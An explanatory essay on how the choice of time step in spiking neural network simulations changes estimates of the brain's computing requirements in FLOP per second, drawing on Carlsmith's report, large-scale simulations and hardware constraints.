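For one neuron with a fixed input, a simulation is accurate if its spike times are close to those of the exact solution. They get closer as the step shrinks, so a modeller can reduce the step until the error is small enough. An average timing error can still mislead, because a simulation may also add or miss spikes. *Numerical analysis for leaky-integrate-fire networks under Euler-Maruyama* (2026) treats these as separate problems. It calculates timing errors only for runs in which every simulated spike has a counterpart in the exact solution, so judging a simulation's accuracy also requires knowing the chance of a mismatch.

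In a chaotic network, spike times do not converge as the time step shrinks. Morrison and colleagues note that adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of a voltage, which is enough to produce completely different spikes a short time later. So neither a run at 0.1 ms nor one at 0.01 ms gives the true spike train. They therefore measured accuracy in a single neuron with realistic input and used the network only to measure computing time.

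Another option is to compare statistics, such as firing rates, the irregularity of intervals between spikes and correlations between neurons. A reasonable test is to run the network several times from slightly different starting points and see whether halving the step changes the statistics by more than they vary between runs. A coarse step can fail this test even when the network is chaotic. Hansel and colleagues' networks had the wrong synchrony, which is a statistical error, and the interpolation example had the wrong firing rate.

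If a model only has to perform a task, its time step can be lengthened as long as its performance doesn't drop. This can allow a much coarser step, but the acceptable step applies only to that task and that network. Spieler and colleagues' model got worse at adding spoken digits as its time bins widened, and Zhu and colleagues' networks came to rely on millisecond timing in a task that did not require it. A network trained with 1 ms steps may also have learned to compensate for their errors, so running it with finer steps could make it perform worse even though the equations would be solved more accurately.

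For most purposes in estimating what the brain needs, spike statistics and task performance are better standards for a model than reproducing every spike over several seconds. A real brain would not meet that stricter standard, because it never repeats its own spikes exactly.

### Steps used in practice

Models built to perform tasks often use a time step of 1 ms. Chris Eliasmith's group, which builds large networks of spiking neurons that recognise digits and remember lists, typically uses this step, as do the examples for a machine-learning simulator in BindsNET's *Neural model specifications*. These programs use simple neurons whose spikes have no shape, so the step doesn't need to be short enough to trace one. But a 1 ms step still limits each neuron to one spike per step and normally rounds delays to whole milliseconds. This rounding can be large compared with real delays, since Oláh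 and colleagues measured an average of only 1.1 ms between a spike in one cortical cell and the first response in the next.

Hardware can also determine the time step. SpiNNaker, a computer made of many small processors for simulating spiking networks in real time, originally used 1 ms steps. *Breaking the millisecond barrier on SpiNNaker* (Lagorce, Stromatias and colleagues, 2015) explains that a spike was sure to cross even a large machine within that time. Each neuron also needed a memory slot for every step of the longest delay, which was 16 ms. Steps of 1 µs would have required a thousand times as many slots and left a thousandth of the time for each update, reducing the number of neurons on a processor from 100 to a handful.

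Lagorce and colleagues reached microsecond resolution by making the neurons event-driven, and used them in real time for a model of sound localisation. To do this, they had to simplify the synapse, so that each input changed the voltage instantly and a neuron could fire only when an input arrived.

*Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* gives 0.1 ms as the typical step for networks meant to resemble biological circuits. Neulite's *Tutorial 1* and *Configuration* use the same step in their examples. Neulite is the simulator behind a 2025 model of the whole mouse cortex that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has almost ten million neurons, each divided into many compartments, and 26 billion synapses (Dueweke, 2025). The full run probably used a 0.1 ms step too, though the example settings do not prove it. GeekWire reported that each simulated second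 took no more than 32 seconds to compute. With a 0.1 ms step, that is at most 3.2 ms of computing per step on average. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, cautioned that running such a model does not make it complete or accurate.

The largest simulations use simpler cells. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, about as many as in a human brain, with 100 trillion synapses. It reports the delays between neurons in time steps instead of milliseconds. The average delay is 76 steps and the maximum is 354. With 1 ms steps, the average signal would take 76 ms to arrive, which is implausibly slow for a human brain. With 0.1 ms steps it would take 7.6 ms, so the step was probably close to 0.1 ms.

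## How the time step changes estimates in FLOP per second

A shorter time step can multiply an estimate of the brain's computing needs or barely change it, depending on what the program updates at each step. Carlsmith's 2020 estimate includes both cases, because he counted operations at synapses per spike and operations in neurons per time step.

### Three ways of counting

Let S be the number of synapses, N the number of neurons, r the average number of spikes that reach a synapse each second, h the time step in seconds and f the number of FLOPs in one update. If a program updates synapses only when spikes arrive, they require

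S × r × f FLOP/s

If it updates every synapse at every step, they require

S × (1/h) × f FLOP/s

And if it updates every neuron at every step, the neurons require

N × (1/h) × f FLOP/s

A complete model needs both neurons and synapses, so its total FLOP per second is the neuron estimate plus one of the two synapse estimates. *SpikingGamma* (2026), a paper on training spiking networks, divides the computation this way, with additions at synapses for every spike and multiplications in neurons at every time step.

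Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 10¹¹ neurons and 0.1 to 1 spikes per synapse per second. He chose this low rate mainly because spikes take energy. He cites a 2003 estimate that cortical neurons average 0.16 spikes per second and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. For the simplest synapse, f is 1 because a spike only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. The table uses one FLOP per update throughout.

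| Time step | Synapses updated on spikes | Synapses updated every step | Neurons updated every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| 1 ms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| 0.1 ms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |

For the same number of synapses, clock-driven updates take 1/(rh) times as many operations as event-driven ones, where r is the firing rate and h is the time step. With a 1 ms step and rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, that is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on his choice to count spikes instead of time steps. Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which would multiply the event-driven figures by 100 to 1,000 but leave the clock-driven ones unchanged.

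His higher estimate uses 100 FLOPs per spike, enough to cover the 40 that Sarpeshkar assigned to the time course of a synaptic current and some other complications. This raises the top of the event-driven range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He allows up to another 100 FLOPs per spike for learning. If every synapse instead took 100 FLOPs at every 1 ms step, the total would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Event-driven counting works only if a program doesn't have to update a synapse between spikes. The short-term plasticity model meets this condition because its equations have an exact solution. Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one cell to another, don't meet it. Chris Eliasmith suggested to Carlsmith that a program could model an electrical synapse as a connection that updates at every step. With a 1 ms step, each one would need as many updates as 1,000 to 10,000 chemical synapses. Electrical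 synapses are thought to be much rarer than chemical ones, but their updates would dominate the count unless they were at least a thousand times rarer.

### How much comes from the step and how much from the model

There are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but a neuron that updates every millisecond does so 1,000 times a second, while a synapse receives at most about one spike a second. Neurons may therefore account for too much of the computation to ignore, so Carlsmith made a separate estimate for what he calls firing decisions, the calculations that turn a neuron's inputs into spikes.

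| Neuron model | FLOPs per step | Time step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Network by Beniaguev and colleagues | About 10⁷ | 1 ms | About 10²¹ |

A ReLU is a simple function from artificial neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. The Izhikevich model needs 130 times as many FLOP per second as a ReLU, with a factor of 10 due to its shorter time step and a factor of 13 due to its equations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 92 times as many as the Izhikevich model. Relative to the ReLU, its shorter step accounts for a factor of 100 and its equations for a factor of 120.

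Biology does not determine either time step. Carlsmith describes the 10 ms step as a rough figure from a model of the retina, and the other steps come from Izhikevich's operation counts. Carlsmith also notes that some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons need steps as short as 0.001 ms. At five operations per step, such a network would need 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four times the figure in the Hodgkin–Huxley row, although its neurons are far simpler. Interpolating the spike times would avoid most of that computation.

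The estimate in the last row is about 8,000 times the Hodgkin–Huxley estimate even though its time step is ten times longer, so the whole increase comes from the model. Carlsmith calculated that the network's first layer takes 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond and the other six layers together take 3.4 million, with each multiplication followed by an addition. Counting both operations gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

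Shorter steps would raise the estimate especially steeply for this network because it rereads a stretch of past input at every step. In Carlsmith's calculation, each layer reads 35 steps of 1 ms. With 0.1 ms steps, each layer would have to read 350 steps to cover the same stretch, and do so ten times as often, so the required compute would rise a hundredfold to about 10²³ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith gave this row little weight, partly because he thought a smaller network might do the same job. Spieler and colleagues later found one with about 8,000 parameters. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per step, their model would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to simulate 10¹¹ neurons at the same 1 ms resolution, roughly a thousandth of the row's estimate. The model does not process past input again at each step, so the compute it needs would grow only in proportion to the number of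 steps.

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku provides a rough check on how much computation detailed cell models need. Feng and colleagues estimated that it ran at 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for nine million neurons. If it kept that speed for the full 32 seconds reported as the maximum per simulated second, it used about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per neuron per simulated second. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons in real time would then take 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to the bottom row of the table. Carlsmith's very loose estimate, using a detailed model of a layer 5 cell, was 10²⁴ FLOP/s. That may be much too high, but the mouse cells may also be simpler.

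### Dendritic branches at every step

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses, and the model adds the inputs and passes the sum through one nonlinear function. Each update takes 1,010 FLOPs if each addition takes one FLOP and the function takes ten. Carlsmith compares this with a neuron whose dendrite has ten branches, each applying its own function to the sum of 100 inputs. Each update of that neuron takes 1,120 FLOPs, or 11% more.

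The branches seem to add little computation because both calculations include all 1,000 synapses at every step. If synapses instead require computation only when spikes arrive, and each receives one spike per second, they take an average of one FLOP per 1 ms step. The cell body's function takes ten, for a total of 11. Adding 100 branches, at 11 FLOPs each, raises the total to 1,111. For 10¹¹ neurons, this is an increase from 1.1 × 10¹⁵ to 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With 0.1 ms steps, the estimate with branches would be about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

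A program could avoid most of this computation by updating a branch only when an input reaches it. In this example, one branch would need updating per millisecond on average, for a total of about 22 FLOPs instead of 1,111. This works if the program can calculate an undisturbed branch's course in advance, such as exponential decay or an NMDA plateau with a known end time. It fails if neighbouring branches or spikes from the cell body keep changing the branch's voltage.

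### When a rate model costs more than exact spike times

Carlsmith guesses that firing rates suffice in many contexts, partly because many results in neuroscience use rates, as do some devices that decode brain activity, with bins of 20 or 100 ms. He also cites the variation in spike times when a stimulus is repeated, although he found this argument hard to make rigorous. In one large simulation, changing a single spike reorganised the whole network's activity within half a second, whereas real brains tolerate noise that shifts their spikes. He adds that even if the dispute over rates and timing were settled, it would still be unclear how accurately a model must predict either one.

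A model based on firing rates does not necessarily need less computing. Suppose that every 10 ms it multiplies each connection's strength by the sending neuron's rate and adds the result to a total. That takes two FLOPs for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, 100 times a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Now suppose a spiking model uses exact times and updates a neuron only when a spike reaches it. It has to find the time since the last input, calculate how far the voltage has decayed and add the new input. If the exponential takes ten operations, the update takes about 14, and the whole brain needs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. For the same number of synapses, the rate model takes 14 times as many operations at one spike per second and 143 times as many at 0.1. The spiking model becomes more expensive only when synapses receive more than about 14 spikes a second. (The comparison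 uses the simplest spiking neuron, which can cross its threshold only when an input arrives.)

A rate model reduces computation mainly when each value represents many neurons. If each unit stood for 100 similar neurons, and the number of connections also fell a hundredfold, the model would need only 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons can vary along only about ten dimensions, so the reduction could be much larger. He said this was the possibility he would most like to investigate further.

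Recording spike times more finely adds information to each spike but doesn't increase the number of spikes or synaptic updates. If a spike is equally likely to fall in any 1 ms bin of a second, its timing carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. On this basis, Carlsmith calculates that a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, takes in about 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. Each spike would carry 13.3 bits with 0.1 ms bins and 16.6 bits with 0.01 ms bins. A 32-bit integer can record times in 0.01 ms units for nearly 12 hours.

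### A small share of very precise neurons

Carlsmith says his estimate could be too low because of cases like the auditory neurons of owls, which respond to timing differences of less than 10 µs. But he thinks such cases may make little difference, either because they are rare or because they depend on combining less precise inputs.

Suppose 1% of neurons need steps of 0.01 ms and the rest need steps of 1 ms. The precise neurons take 100 times as many steps, so the total cost of the neurons, compared with using 1 ms throughout, is

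0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99

With the Izhikevich model, halving the time step from 1 ms to 0.5 ms raises the estimate from 1.3 × 10¹⁵ to 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Running every neuron at 0.01 ms would take 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If only 0.1% of neurons needed the 0.01 ms step and the rest ran at 1 ms, the total would be 10% higher than with every neuron at 1 ms. If 10% needed it, the total would be about 11 times as high. Event-driven synapses would need the same amount of compute in every case.

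*OACM* describes an existing mixed method, a simulator that runs quiet parts of a network event by event and busy parts with a fixed clock. A simulator that mixed time steps would also have to deliver spikes with fine time stamps to the neurons that use the fine step, even when the sender uses the coarse one. If a sender with a 1 ms step rounds its spikes to the nearest millisecond, a receiver that updates every 0.01 ms can't recover the lost timing.

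### Whether a program must pay for every step

In the example from Morrison and colleagues, a neuron has 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second, so almost every 1 ms step contains an input and almost none can be skipped. But with 1,000 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second at each, inputs arrive 10 ms apart on average, and about 90% of 1 ms steps contain none if the inputs are random. For the whole brain, updating neurons only when spikes arrive takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ updates a second, however finely the program records time. A clock-driven program needs 10¹⁴ updates a second with 1 ms steps, 10¹⁵ with 0.1 ms steps and 10¹⁷ with 0.001 ms steps. Very fine resolution therefore requires many more updates only if a program reaches it by taking more steps.

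Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, suggested to Carlsmith that a program could also reduce computation by accumulating a neuron's inputs over several steps, then calculating all of its output spikes for that period at once. Suppose the calculation for a 10 ms batch takes 26 FLOPs, twice as many as one step of the Izhikevich model. Modeling the brain's neurons would then take 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of 1.3 × 10¹⁵, a fivefold reduction.

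The program would still have to store when each input arrived within the batch, at least for neurons that respond to the order or coincidence of their inputs. Feedback is a harder problem. If neuron A fires 2 ms into a batch, B may respond at 4 ms and affect A again at 6 ms, but the program has already calculated A's output for all 10 ms. It could go back and recalculate, which would reduce the saving in computation, or accept the error. Batches no longer than the shortest delay between neurons avoid the problem. Since Oláh and colleagues measured an average delay of 1.1 ms between connected cortical cells, batches in local circuits could last about 1 ms at most. That could reduce computation by up to a factor of ten compared with 0.1 ms steps, but would not reduce it compared with 1 ms steps.

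According to Carlsmith, Sarpeshkar's estimate appears to budget for the Hodgkin–Huxley model only when a neuron fires, allowing 1,200 FLOPs per spike, enough to run the model for 1 ms. At Sarpeshkar's rate of five spikes per second, 10¹¹ neurons would need 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 1/200 of the figure in the Hodgkin–Huxley row, because each neuron would spend only 5 of every 1,000 milliseconds firing. However, a program has to track a neuron's voltage between spikes to determine when it will fire. Sarpeshkar's synaptic budget may cover part of this work, since it includes the time course of each current.

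Synaptic computation accounts for most of Sarpeshkar's total. With 240 trillion synapses, five spikes per second and 50 FLOPs per spike, ten of them for learning, the estimate is 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar presented this as a lower bound, but it depends heavily on the firing rate. At Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same calculation gives 1.2 × 10¹⁵ to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

### What real computers do with sparse events

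Reducing the number of operations a model needs does not always make it run faster on a real computer. Many neural network programs multiply by zero when a unit is inactive, because processors handle large, regular blocks of numbers efficiently. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one, and counts only the necessary operations. He also assumes that memory and communication never delay the processor.

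The nodes on which Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons had a combined peak speed of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the simulation sustained only 2.4 × 10¹⁶, or 1.1% of the peak. These figures measure the machine's speed, not the computing needed for one second of brain activity, because a simulation can run slower or faster than real time. Memory was the main limit on delivering spikes, since each spike makes the processor access scattered addresses and do very little arithmetic at them. Messages between processors averaged only 357 bytes, while network links need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed.

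Suppose a clock-driven program could reach 50% of a machine's peak speed and an event-driven program only 1% on the same machine. With a 1 ms time step, the event-driven program would need 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer operations but would run only 20 to 200 times faster.

Clock-driven synapses could also need more memory bandwidth than the hardware provides. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes one byte and the program reads all of them every millisecond, it must read 10¹⁷ bytes per second. The fastest memory in the nodes Feng and colleagues used can supply about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second in total. With 0.1 ms steps, the program would have to read 10¹⁸ bytes per second, almost seven times what that memory can supply.

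Programs sometimes do extra arithmetic to save memory. Feng and colleagues developed a method that regenerates connections from a random-number formula when they are needed to transmit spikes, instead of storing them. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22% of the original in a test. Carlsmith recounts that Izhikevich, in an earlier large simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic strengths, so he regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Halving the time step would have doubled the work of both rebuilding the connections and updating the neurons.

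Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, conclude that memory capacity and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing power does. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) likewise identifies memory as the limit for simulations on graphics processors. Even a correct FLOP estimate may therefore be of little use in determining which computer could run the model.

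### Two higher estimates

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. As Carlsmith reports, their figures ranged from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of neural populations to 10⁴³ for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules, with 10¹⁸ for a spiking network and 10²⁵ for a model that includes the cell's metabolism. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary level of detail lay between a spiking network and metabolism. The attendees were probably not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

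Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts by the number of time steps. For the spiking network, Carlsmith points out that 10¹⁵ parts, 10 FLOPs per part per step and 1,000 steps per second should give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second rather than 10¹⁸. If the parts are synapses and update only when spikes arrive, at 0.1 to 1 per second, the total is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. With the same number of synapses, counting this way lowers the estimate for a spiking network to roughly Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a population model.

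The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers arrived at 10²¹ FLOP/s in a 2015 blog post, and considered it an underestimate. The calculation uses only 200 time steps per second, or one every 5 ms:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹

The first factor is the number of neurons in the brain, and the second is the number of time steps per second. The brackets contain 10,000 synapses and 250 dendritic branches per neuron, each counted at the five most recent time steps. Multiplying the brackets implies a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse at one of those steps with a branch at one of those steps.

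Most of those combinations are unnecessary. A synapse sits on one branch and affects other branches only through the combined effect of its own, so a program can add the work for synapses and branches instead of multiplying it. It can also store the effects of past activity in a few values that it updates as it runs. With both changes, the calculation becomes 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 + 250), or 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 6,000 times less. If each synapse receives one spike a second, only 50 of a neuron's 10,000 synapses are active in a given step, and the total falls to about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One operation per branch may be far too few, so this is not a good estimate of the brain's needs, but it shows that the 10²¹ came mostly from how the factors were combined.

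A shorter step would also greatly increase the estimate from Dettmers's formula. Five steps of 5 ms cover 25 ms of history, and covering the same history in 1 ms steps would take 25 steps. The number of steps per second and the number of steps in each of the two histories would all grow fivefold, so the total would grow 125-fold, to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP/s. A program that carries its state forward from one step to the next would need only five times as much computing.

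### Emulating neurons and matching what the brain does

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. An emulation of individual neurons needs a method accurate enough to calculate their spikes. Carlsmith instead asked how much computing is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, by any method. A program that performs tasks this well need not model neurons or have a time step in milliseconds.

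He illustrates the difference with the V100, a graphics processor with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick, which gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting every synapse at every millisecond could overestimate the computation needed to model the brain for the same reason. It could also underestimate it if synapses and neurons do more than the model includes.

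Estimates based on performance also have a time resolution, but it comes from the task. Carlsmith discusses one by Hans Moravec, who assumed that each of the retina's million output cells detects edges or motion ten times a second, with 100 calculations each time. That gives 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina, which scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain. Carlsmith made similar estimates from a program that classifies ten images a second. If either task needed 100 updates a second, its estimates would rise tenfold, regardless of the neurons' jitter.

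Taking all his methods together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. The first figure is a hundredth of the smallest total for updating every synapse each millisecond. He did not claim to have found the minimum. Someone who wants to emulate each neuron could accept his view and still need far more computing power.

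*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) measures civilisation's computing in "brain-equivalents" of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ drawn from the literature. The paper uses this figure as a unit of comparison, not as an estimate of the computing needed to reproduce a mind, and bases it on counts of synaptic events. If it had instead counted operations at every synapse every millisecond, a brain-equivalent would be 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the same computers would equal a tenth to a hundredth as many brains.

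*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as a human benchmark to estimate how many AI systems with traits such as agency and personality future chips could run. Raising the benchmark to 10¹⁷ would cut the number of human-scale systems a given supply of chips could run by a factor of 100. Shiller also estimates how many such systems people will want, and the benchmark does not affect that estimate. Shiller expects demand to be the tighter limit in most cases, so the hundredfold change would matter only if chips could then run fewer systems than people want.
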